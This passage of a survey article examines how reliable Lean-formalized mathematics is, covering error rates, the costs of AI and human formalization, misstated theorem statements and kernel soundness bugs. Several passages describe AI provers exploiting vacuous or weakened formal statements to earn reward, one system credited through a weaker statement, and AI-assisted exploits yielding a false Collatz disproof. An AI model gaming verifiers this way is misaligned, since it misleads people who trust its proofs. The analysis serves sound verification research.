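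*PaperFormalizer* reports tests on its developers' own papers. Besides the five faulty results out of seven, they had to revise 15 of the 29 results in a second paper. These papers come from an applied field, and three papers by one team can't establish a general error rate. Mayeux (2026), in *Towards a Bridge Layer Between Bibliographic and Formalized Mathematical Knowledge*, also tested his own work and found a much lower rate of errors. Of 45 statements in one of his papers, 43 could be formalized as printed, one was false and had to be corrected, and one turned out to be unproved.

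Mayeux proposes a database that would record such results for every published paper and label each statement as certified, corrected, refuted without a correction, open or untested. Nearly every statement would start as untested. The *Annals* study covered about 50 theorems, while MathSciNet, the main index of published mathematics, has over 4.5 million entries.

Famous theorems are a biased sample too, because people formalize them after decades of scrutiny. This matters for a question raised in *formal proofs /query*, a 2014 post on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. The post asked whether the mathematical community had ever accepted a proof, formalized it, and only then found a major error that nobody could fix. Its author thought it unlikely that this had happened without everyone hearing about it. *Errors discovered as a result of formalization* (Chow, 2020) recalled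 that in 2014 there had seemed to be no examples of even a significant error found this way, and pointed to two recent ones that Chow found convincing. But until recently, formalization was so laborious that few people would have spent years on a theorem they suspected was false.

### Sound in substance, or "known to the experts"?

Many mathematicians accept that papers contain mistakes but think the important results are right. Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought serious mistakes were rare. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) speak of a "refereeing crisis", but they also think that relying on experts' intuition works remarkably well and that gaps can usually be filled. They quote Buzzard's description of referees as "convincing themselves that the methods used in the paper are strong enough". A referee who does this could easily miss a false lemma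 and still be right about the theorem.

The formalization record mostly supports this view. The corrections to the *Annals* theorems were nearly all trivial, and the main claim behind MIP* = RE still held after a long list of repairs. The theorem affected by the divided-powers problem also turned out to be true. Voevodsky's false theorem is the clearest exception among the older cases, though the community had become wary enough to stop using it.

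Buzzard has a different worry about the Langlands program, which is that some of its arguments may not be written down anywhere. When a paper relies on a result that is "known to the experts", neither a referee nor a formalizer has a text to check. The experts may well be right, but even a good mathematician can think a step is short when it needs a lot of work. Bloch's missing argument took 30 pages and several years to supply.

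The *Annals* study can't settle this. Browning and colleagues write that theorems about automorphic representations and Shimura varieties, which are central to the Langlands program, are often essentially impossible even to state in Lean at the moment. So most of the theorems they could test were far from the area that worries Buzzard.

The classification of finite simple groups takes over ten thousand pages, and few people have understood all of it. The cryptographer D. J. Bernstein, who keeps a list of errors in published proofs, records that in October 2026 the company Axiom Math gave counterexamples to more than 30 published claims related to the classification. A false claim about these groups doesn't necessarily affect the main theorem, and adding a condition may repair many of the claims. Still, this is a lot of errors for one specialist literature, and it suggests that the reassuring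 results from famous theorems and easily stated ones may not carry over to long, technical work that only a few experts read.

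## What formal certainty costs in labour, money and computation

For most of its history, formalization took too much work to use on ordinary papers, so people saved it for theorems that seemed worth years of effort. That changed quickly. In October 2026, the mathematician Scott Armstrong reported in *Autoformalization is now very easy* that AI agents had formalized a 145-page paper of his in about 36 hours. It is hard to say exactly how much cheaper this was than the older projects, because most of those teams kept no accounts.

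### Years, people and money

One of the largest early projects formalized the odd order theorem, which says that every finite group with an odd number of elements breaks down into simple commutative pieces. *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem*, by Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues, describes six years of work in Rocq, then called Coq. The table compares this project with three others.

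| Project | Time | People | Work-years | Lines of code | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd order theorem | 6 years, from 2006 | 15 authors | not reported | about 40,000, plus libraries | not reported |
| Flyspeck | 11 years, from 2003 | groups in Munich, Hanoi and Pittsburgh, and others | about 20 | about 500,000 | not reported |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | 19 months, from December 2020 | about 20 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
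| Fermat at Imperial | 5 years, to September 2029 | an open project led by Buzzard | not reported | no reliable figure | about £1 million |

*Theory-Level Autoformalization* gives the starting years and durations for the first two in a list of major projects. The durations are in calendar time, which is a poor guide to labour. Only Flyspeck has an estimate in work-years, which Hales gives as a single round number.

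In *(auto)formalization, but why*, Lee (2026) gives the dates of the Liquid Tensor Experiment and names about twenty participants. Twenty people working full-time for 19 months would come to more than thirty work-years, but the true figure is probably much lower, since few of them can have done so.

The Fermat project has the clearest budget. The EPSRC, a British public research funder, funds it through a grant to Imperial College London. Buzzard writes on the Xena blog that the grant is £1 million, while *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) gives about £934,000.

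### How much longer a formal proof is

The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who created an early language for formal proofs called Automath, noticed that translating a text into it made the text longer by a roughly constant factor, "something like 10 or 20". Freek Wiedijk's web page *The "de Bruijn factor"* turns this observation into a definition:

de Bruijn factor = size of the formal text ÷ size of the informal text.

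In *The De Bruijn Factor*, Wiedijk compares the size of a formalization with the size of the informal text as a TeX file, the format in which mathematicians type their papers. Wiedijk compresses both files first, so that long names and blank space make little difference. In three examples, the compressed formal file was about four times as large as the informal one.

Formalizing the odd order theorem gave a similar result. According to *blow-up factor*, a post on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, roughly 250 pages became about 40,000 lines of formal proof. If a printed page has about 35 lines, the original has 8,750 lines, and the factor is 40,000 ÷ 8,750, or about 4.6. This only approximates Wiedijk's measure, which uses compressed files instead of line counts, but it agrees with the "4 or 5" in the post.

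Those 40,000 lines don't include the background libraries. Gonthier (2017) credits the project's library with making it possible to write a formal proof comparable in size to the textbook one. Other projects have needed many more lines per page.

| Project | Pages | Lines of code | Lines per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd order theorem | 250 | 40,000 | 160 |
| Combinatorics textbook (AI) | 500 | 130,000 | 260 |
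| Flyspeck | 300 | 500,000 | 1,700 |
| Armstrong's paper (AI) | 145 | 270,000 | 1,900 |
| Sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions (mostly AI) | 40 | 200,000 | 5,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (AI) | 2,000–3,000 | 10.5 million | 3,500–5,300 |

The page count for Fermat is Buzzard's estimate for the complete proof, and the line count leaves out generated boilerplate. Flyspeck's lines also cover large computer calculations that take up little space in the text.

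Most of the variation probably comes from how much background the library already contains. Gloeckle and colleagues chose their combinatorics textbook partly because Mathlib had everything needed to start on it. A research paper can cite a deep theorem in one line, but if the library lacks that theorem, someone has to formalize it.

Asher gives the example of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, which OpenAI disproved in May 2026. A formal version of the disproof that assumed two results from class field theory, a branch of number theory, took about 33,000 lines of code. The complete version took 1.2 million lines, so about 97% of the code was there to avoid those two assumptions.

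AI-written code is also repetitive. In an assessment that Anthropic published, Claude reported that about a fifth of the lines in its Fermat proof files were exact copies of code elsewhere in the project. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files.

### Where the labour went

The human projects also spent much of their time formalizing background mathematics that their proof assistants lacked. The odd order team had to build libraries for finite groups, linear algebra, Galois theory and the algebraic numbers, according to *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem*. For Flyspeck, John Harrison contributed libraries on trigonometry, calculus in several variables, measure, convex sets and polyhedra. The Liquid Tensor Experiment team spent the second year largely on general algebra that was missing from Lean.

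Obvious steps take time too. Flyspeck has a separate named lemma for the fact that the two smaller angles of a right triangle add up to 90 degrees, and anyone who wants to use it has to find that name. Hales writes that searching takes up much of the time spent on formal proofs, and he recorded about ten thousand of his own searches.

Hales also spent years improving the proof on paper. Each week he considered whether revising the mathematics or formalizing the existing version would help more, and until shortly before the end he always concluded that revising would. Some of Flyspeck's 20 work-years therefore went into new mathematics, which a team translating a polished proof would not need.

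Definitions take a lot of work to change because so much comes to depend on them. Flyspeck ended up with three slightly different libraries for lists because contributors had brought them from different proof assistants. The AI agents in the textbook study had the same problem with partitions, which are ways of writing a whole number as a sum. They defined the same kind of partition separately in three chapters, then added a shared definition to replace all three. Two chapters switched to it. The third had 8,000 lines built on its own definition, so the agents kept that definition and proved it equivalent to the shared one.

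The hardest part of the textbook was the Bender–Knuth involution, a way of rearranging a table of numbers that takes five pages to define and justify. The agents wrote two definitions of it for different proofs, and both were wrong. They proved the lemmas that held for the faulty definitions and posted counterexamples to the others, but did not trace the failures to the definitions.

Finished proofs need upkeep because proof assistants and their libraries keep changing. After Flyspeck was complete, Harrison changed how his analysis library handled limits, so the project's files had to change too. The problem was bigger for Claude's Fermat proof, where 26% of the 29,511 proof files changed and 19% needed individual repair when the project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 and the matching version of Mathlib.

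### The price of a machine-written proof

The textbook study gives the most detailed public account of the resources used in a large AI formalization. Over one week, about 30,000 runs of AI agents processed 83 billion input tokens (words or parts of words) and wrote 561 million output tokens. The input is much larger because an agent processes its earlier conversation again at every step.

At full price this would have cost $430,000. AI companies charge much less for rereading text they have stored, but the study did not log how often this happened. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate the actual cost at about $100,000, which is $200 per page or $300 for each of the 340 theorems and definitions they had chosen as targets. They think this is no more than the salaries of a team of human experts. The estimate covers only the use of the model, not their own time.

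Much of the money was wasted. Restarts cut off runs that had used about half of the input tokens, and agents kept trying to prove theorems that the book only mentions. Gloeckle and colleagues expect that better organization alone could make the process three to ten times cheaper.

Their figures also show that fixing reported problems used more tokens than proving assigned theorems. "Maintainer" agents, which fixed problems that others had reported, used 54% of the tokens. Their work included both filling gaps in proofs and reorganizing code across many files. "Prover" agents, each of which had one theorem to prove, used 30%.

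The accounts for Fermat are much less detailed. Anthropic reports that the work took 11 days, dozens of agents and about six billion output tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* multiplies the token count by the $50 per million tokens that Anthropic charges for a comparable model and gets $300,000, which it calls "an illustration rather than a cost".

That sum leaves out the input tokens, which Anthropic has not published. In the textbook study, output tokens made up only about $14,000 of the estimated $100,000. If the proportion was the same for Fermat, the run would have cost about $2.1 million at list prices, more than Buzzard's whole grant. This is a very rough guess, because the agents worked on a different platform and may have reread far less, and Anthropic presumably pays less than list price for its own model. Staff time and the failed earlier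 attempts, which supplied about 7% of the final code apart from boilerplate, would add to the total. Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million, which can't be determined from the published figures.

Individuals can now carry out smaller projects. Armstrong used several $200 subscriptions and a server with many processors. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. Mitchell Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use on their own papers. But these subscriptions charge a flat fee, and the computing may cost the AI company more than the user pays.

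### What has not become as cheap

Flyspeck took 20 work-years to produce half a million lines, which is about 25,000 lines per person per year, or a little over 100 per working day. Claude wrote more than a million lines a day. This comparison overstates Claude's advantage because much of its code is boilerplate or copied, but even a tenth of its rate would be about a thousand times one person's.

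Review has not sped up to match. Mathlib's human-reviewed code took seven years to write, according to Asher, which works out at about 1,000 lines a day. At that pace, reviewing Claude's Fermat code would take almost 30 years. Nobody needs to review it to trust the theorem, but anyone who wants to build on the intermediate results has to understand their statements.

The *Annals* project shows the same imbalance on a smaller scale. Buzzard's group took ten months to state the 50 theorems, and outside teams then proved 40 of them in under two months.

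Mathlib's reviewers already have more than they can handle. According to The Next Web, the library has around 3,000 open proposed changes, over 600 of which are waiting for review. Mathlib does not accept reviews by AI, and its reviewers are reluctant to look at AI-written code because most of what they receive is poor.

One response is to limit what people have to read. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that on the platform behind the Fermat proof, a person can approve the main theorem, the definitions it uses and a few milestone lemmas one by one, and agents can then add any number of other lemmas without review. This keeps the work manageable, but it doesn't make the other lemmas fit for reuse.

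Large proofs also take a lot of computation to check. Buzzard found that the Fermat proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib on a machine with 96 processor cores. Anthropic reports 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 cores with 512 GiB of memory, a machine few mathematicians have. Asher reports another 15 hours for comparator, which can need up to 300 GB.

Maintenance may eventually require little human labour, because AI agents can repair broken files as well as write new ones. Understanding is harder to automate, since the point is for a person to understand. Anthropic released the Fermat code without comments because the agents' notes had mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. According to the project's documentation, nobody has refereed the code as mathematics.

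### How fast to formalize everything

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, published in October 2026, Avigad, Buzzard and five other members of the Lean community warn against formalizing all of mathematics as quickly as possible. They support the goal and expect AI to do much of the work, but they argue that a formal proof has little value if nobody uses it. Few people seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so a formal proof of it is valuable mainly if it helps people generalize results, connect different fields or find better concepts. Avigad and colleagues think Claude's formal proof "probably has little ongoing value".

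The main example is sphere packing in higher dimensions. A human team was formalizing Maryna Viazovska's results when a company, Math, Inc., used AI to finish the formalization in early 2026. The team tried to clean up the company's code for the 8-dimensional case, but found it easier to throw the code away and write a better version, still with a lot of help from AI.

They do see value in checking correctness when a result is in doubt. OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up is mostly incomprehensible to readers, and the Lean version is a large part of why people believe it. This exception could become very important if AI systems keep producing proofs that nobody can follow.

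Avigad and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a bad formalization is worse than none. They fear that a hasty project could discourage good research, disrupt the habits that mathematics depends on and set the field back decades. The sphere-packing story is weak evidence for this, because the team lost some time and then carried on. But people may well be less willing to spend years on a careful library after a company has announced that the work is done.

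Asher argues for speed because AI systems are producing mathematics faster than people can read it. Before a machine can check a new theorem, someone has to formalize the decades of work it depends on. At present each group formalizes its own background, in incompatible forms. Asher wants this work done once, and backs Jared Duker Lichtman's proposal for a coordinated project modelled on the Human Genome Project. Lichtman estimates that all known mathematics would take about 10 billion lines of Lean, several hundred times the size of the Fermat proof.

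Gloeckle and colleagues also want to start with shared foundations, which they think would require formalizing 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks. At $100,000 each, the cost of their own book, the total would be $100 million to $1 billion, though they expect savings that would greatly reduce it.

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Asher wants a single public library that defines each concept once, and he says the Fermat code would be difficult to build on. Alonso (2026), in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, reports that Avigad and colleagues think most of mathematics could be formalized within three years, perhaps sooner. The two sides mainly disagree about how much care should come first. Avigad and colleagues want public review and fixed standards from the start, and oppose accepting bad code and fixing it later.

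The cost figures support spending scarce expert time on definitions early and leaving most of the proofs to machines. An AI system can replace a clumsy proof cheaply without changing anything else, but a clumsy definition gets harder to replace with every theorem that uses it, as the agents found with their 8,000 lines on partitions. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which presents the findings of 32 mathematicians, similarly recommends that subject experts guide how people build and maintain formal libraries.

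In November 2026 the company Axiom released a formalization of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page online reference on algebraic geometry, in about 16 million lines. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents it as a reusable library, with a link from every formal statement to the original text. This addresses part of the criticism of the Fermat code, but it is not yet known whether mathematicians will build on the library.

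## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Now that formal proofs are easy to produce, more of the remaining risk is in the statements. A kernel cannot detect when a statement has been formalized incorrectly, so a correct proof can establish the wrong theorem.

### Two ways to misstate Fermat's Last Theorem

Kevin Buzzard's November 2026 post on the Xena blog includes a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

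`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

If someone states Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as "aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n > 2", Lean compiles the statement without an error, because compiling only confirms that it is well formed. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 is a counterexample. No proof of the statement will compile, so anyone who works seriously on a proof has a good chance of discovering the mistake.

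Now suppose that someone remembers to exclude zero but writes the condition backwards, as a < 0 instead of 0 < a. No natural number is less than 0, so the theorem covers no cases and is vacuously true. The proof takes one line, because the condition is contradictory and anything follows from a contradiction. Lean would accept this as a proof of a theorem named `fermat_last_theorem`.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a misstated problem in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems for testing AI provers. N was meant to be the shortest period of a repeating pattern, so the formal version required that no number smaller than N be a period. But 0 is smaller than N and counts as a period, because every pattern matches itself after a shift of 0 steps. The condition can never hold, so a prover can derive the conclusion from the contradiction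 without doing any combinatorics.

When formal statements are used to reward a model in training, one that is too easy does more damage than an impossible one. In training like that of Ren and colleagues, every attempt at the version of Fermat that doesn't exclude zero fails, so the model learns nothing and only computing time is wasted. On the version with a < 0, every attempt that exploits the contradiction scores 1, and training makes that approach more likely. The other attempts score 0, even if they contain sensible work on elliptic curves. The model therefore gets better at searching the conditions for mistakes.

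A false formal statement is also dangerous if the system can earn credit for disproving it. Google DeepMind and outside contributors maintain Formal Conjectures, a collection of thousands of Lean statements that includes many open problems. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Conjectures*, explain that a solver may settle a yes-or-no question in the collection by proving either the statement or its negation. Under that rule, if a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem omitted the requirement that *a*, *b* and *c* be positive, a model could earn credit for disproving it with *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 and *n* = 3.

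Both kinds of mistake distort test scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 benchmark problems that were impossible as written and gave them to two AI provers, which solved none. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In another benchmark, ProofNet, some statements had been too weak, and correcting them lowered the provers' scores. The two effects can partly cancel, so a benchmark's overall score can look reasonable even if many of its statements are wrong.

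### What goes wrong in translation

According to Browning and colleagues, Formal Conjectures had 3,604 formalized statements on 2 October 2026, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations. That is about one fix for every seven statements. This ratio isn't an error rate, because some statements needed several fixes and others presumably still contain unnoticed mistakes.

Firsching and colleagues sort a smaller set of 291 corrected misformalizations by cause. (They also give a much larger total of 7,559 statements, which includes tests and other supporting facts.)

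| Cause | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 140 | The formal version leaves out a condition that the source gives. |
| A convention of Lean or Mathlib | 103 | A definition ignores how Lean treats the number 0. |
| An unwritten convention in the source | 23 | The source says N but means "every large enough N". |
| A misquotation in the literature | 15 | A later paper drops the "at most" from a condition. |
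| Lean's grammar | 9 | A bracket is in the wrong place. |
| A mathematical error in the source | 1 | The problem as published is not the one its author intended. |

Most of these mistakes, 252 of the 291, arose in the translation into Lean. One was in a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x + 1. In Lean a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients beyond the highest power that appears are 0. Zero is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition, and any statement about all such polynomials would have been true.

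Firsching and colleagues also report an audit of 100 statements from an early release, all either solved problems or supporting facts. The audit found 14 that did not match their source. Seven differed slightly but were at least as hard as the intended problem, four were impossible to prove, and three were too weak. Only the three weak statements could lead to a prover being credited with a result it hadn't proved. The auditors regard 14 as a minimum, and every contribution to the collection has to pass human review.

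### Four questions about AI-written proofs

Buzzard's post sets out four questions to ask before believing that Lean has checked a theorem, particularly if an AI system wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated, using only the standard axioms?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

A computer can do most of the work of answering the last three questions, but the first still needs a human reader. The usual test for the fourth is whether other checkers agree. De Moura reports that Lean now has a single command, `lake check --paranoid`, that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others.

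Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* shows how much the answers to the four questions can differ. In November 2026, the AI model instances that write the Artificial Wasteland website asked the four questions about the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Two files no longer compiled under the latest release of Lean. Eight theorems described on the pages as not using a particular axiom now depended on it, because Lean's own library had changed. After repairs, all six kernel checks accepted every file. Yet 13 descriptions on the website had overstated what the files proved, which no kernel could have detected because the descriptions were in English.

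### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, which partly answers Buzzard's first question. For example, paper 194 proves Lech's conjecture in commutative algebra, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls the corollary impressive in itself, but readers who see "Lean code" beside the paper could easily assume that Lean has checked the proof of the conjecture.

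OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company is sharing formalizations of "many of the proofs" and will add more. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes a warning in OpenAI's repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step if anyone had formalized it. But more than half of the papers had no code, so a single error could easily have fallen among them by chance. It tells us very little about how reliable the formalized papers are.

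By 12 November nobody had systematically put the other three questions to the whole release. Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

A newer OpenAI release has a similar gap between the papers and the code. Six papers dated 4 December concern the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which states that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's notion of smoothness. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim infinitely many counterexamples, which the checked theorem does not cover.

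### The right theorem with a different proof

As with Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a Lean proof can establish a paper's main statement without following every step of its argument. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, for example, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to formalize in Lean the argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². The polynomial is indeed never negative there, but the factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. The chatbot found the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound.

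Bastounis and colleagues found milder differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean version needs m + 5, because it estimates an infinite sum differently. The Lean lemma is therefore weaker and does not confirm the printed bound. They do not say that the printed bound is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem.

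They also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, the impossible task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. This argument doesn't establish how often a good translator gets an ordinary paper wrong.

### Thousands of lines of definitions

Some results, like Fermat's Last Theorem, have enormous proofs but short statements. One of OpenAI's October papers takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. A reader who trusts Mathlib therefore has very little else to check in the statement.

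The classification of finite simple groups is much harder. It states that every finite simple group belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. Mathlib lacks definitions of most of the sporadic groups, so when Axiom announced a formal proof, its statement relied on an AI-written library called Tau Ceti. The file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines from that library, and about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

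A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in algebraic geometry, depends on even more code. It uses over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, partly because Mathlib does not yet define the cycle class map, one of the conjecture's basic ingredients. A mistake anywhere in those lines could change what the formal statement means without changing its final line.

### Ways to catch a wrong statement

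Human review misses many unfaithful statements. Formal Conjectures requires reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics, yet the audit found at least 14 unfaithful statements in 100. Reviewers of the *Annals* statements missed mistakes in 11 of 50. Benjamin Friedman's essay on Proofs and Prompts describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who tries to refute each claim, and it treats Lean as a mechanized sceptic. A human reviewer still has to play the sceptic for the formal statement, by looking for a case like a = b = c = 0.

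It also helps to settle on the statement before anyone has a proof. Firsching and colleagues report that when others proved a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, they used a statement already in the collection. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes formalization also used the collection's existing statement, with only technical changes. A statement fixed in advance can still be wrong, but the prover can't have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

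AI audits find mistakes that reviewers miss, as they did for the *Annals* statements, but they can produce many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems, most chosen because people had already identified errors or corrections. The model detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right. Newer models may well do better. Simple programs can also search for known traps, such as Lean's rule that 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers. Across 13 versions of five benchmarks, such programs raised 4,833 warnings and proved that 398 were real defects.

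Another approach is to test a definition by proving small facts that should follow if it is right, as the Liquid Tensor team did. Such facts make up more than a third of Formal Conjectures. A test that x + 1 has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition of those polynomials. But a test catches only the mistakes its author thought to look for.

AI provers can search more widely. Google DeepMind regularly runs its AlphaProof system on the whole collection, trying both to prove and to disprove each statement, and Firsching and colleagues say the results mainly reveal misformalizations. A very short proof of a famous open problem is a good reason to reread the statement. Even then, people may disagree about whether the proof exploited a flaw. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that another AI system, Aristotle, solved Erdős's problem 124 only by exploiting a weaker version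 than Erdős intended. Firsching and colleagues mention an unintended extra condition in the formal statement, but say Aristotle's proof didn't use it. The two accounts may refer to different flaws.

A long and difficult proof, however, is some evidence that the statement is right. Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence for Axiom's statement of the classification is that Axiom's system proved it. The reasoning is that most random mistakes in stating a deep theorem make it false, and nobody can prove a false statement. If the definition of one sporadic group described some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false.

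This reasoning is good, but it works in only one direction. If a definition is too broad and lets extra groups onto the list, the claim that every finite simple group is on it is still true and is easier to prove. In the audit of 100 statements, a successful proof would have ruled out only four of the 14 unfaithful statements, the impossible ones. The difficulty of the proof provides some further reassurance, because an empty or trivial statement would not normally need thousands of pages of group theory. A reward of 1 for every accepted proof does not reflect that difficulty.

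Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, accepts that formal definitions and statements can be subtly wrong, but still wants mathematicians who publish AI-generated results to supply formal proofs. He argues that a formal proof is easier to check than a long, unfamiliar informal one, and much more likely to be right. That seems correct for a proved theorem, where the proof also helps to test the statement. Nobody has proved the Hodge conjecture, so for now readers and tests must catch any errors in the 10,000 lines of definitions behind its formal statement.

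## Defects found in the proof checkers themselves

A correct formal statement doesn't guarantee that a theorem is true if the kernel accepts an invalid proof of it. Mathematicians used to worry little about this because they knew of very few soundness bugs. But between late July and mid-September 2026, Lean's developers fixed eight such bugs in the kernel and the code around it, all found by people working with AI systems.

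### Why soundness bugs seemed a small risk

Breitner writes that Lean's combination of a small kernel and independent checkers worked well for many years, with very few relevant bugs. Users of older proof assistants had a similar experience. In a discussion with Schmalz and Mark on the Isabelle mailing list, Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote that he had never seen a piece of work "spoilt by soundness bugs in a theorem prover". He had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, wrong axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties.

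The checkers did have bugs. Mark thought that most or perhaps all of the HOL family of proof assistants had at some stage mishandled substitution, the operation of putting an expression in place of a variable. For example, for every number x there is a number y different from x, so this should still hold whatever we put in place of x. But if we put in y, we get "there is a number y different from y", which is false. A kernel that doesn't rename one of the variables first will accept false statements.

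Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, says that people have found a few such bugs in his own system, Isabelle, more than in HOL Light or HOL4 but far fewer than in some other systems. He adds that several soundness bugs in Rocq came from the part of its kernel that handles pattern matching in recursive functions.

Years of trouble-free use are weaker evidence of a proof checker's soundness than they seem. Triggering the Lean bugs of 2026 required deliberately constructed input, which people writing ordinary mathematics would almost never produce. The kernel could therefore check millions of lines of honest proofs without exposing any of these bugs.

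AI systems made it easier to search for the unusual inputs that expose defects. In an early example from April 2026, someone fuzzed a formally verified program, meaning they ran it on large amounts of malformed data. This exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, as kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes. The proofs about the program did not cover the runtime.

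Then, in July, Patrick Hulin found a kernel bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on the 22nd. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to get any statement accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had more direct ways to do this. The bug did not affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs.

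### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The next bug did affect comparator. It came to light through the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that you eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you repeatedly halve the number when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, and nobody has found an exception. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

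On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no placeholders, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Nanoda is the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language from the kernel's.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, describes a bug in how the kernel handled nested definitions, in which the thing being defined appears inside another structure. For instance, a tree can be defined as a point with a list of smaller trees attached. The kernel rewrites such a definition into a simpler form, and a part that dropped out during the rewriting could go unchecked. Lean's ordinary front end does check that part, so the exploit had to bypass the front end and send the definition straight to the kernel.

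Nanoda did not have this bug, but it had an unrelated one, a missing check on another kind of expression. The false proof exploited both. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available a week before anyone reported the kernel bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

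On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that has no valid proof and implies every other statement. He reported it, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later, but the original false proof had by then been public for three days. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced the patched version the same day and advised anyone who checks untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well.

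A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author, Mario Carneiro, had copied the official design for this part. Carneiro was also writing a proof that lean4lean is correct, but the proof did not yet cover these definitions. De Moura says that finishing it would have exposed the bug.

Some people proposed removing the feature that let the exploit bypass the front end. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel has to reject a bad definition wherever it comes from.

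### The bug hunt in August

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers look for more bugs, using an AI system that specializes in cybersecurity. By 1 August the search had found six more programming mistakes in the kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them.

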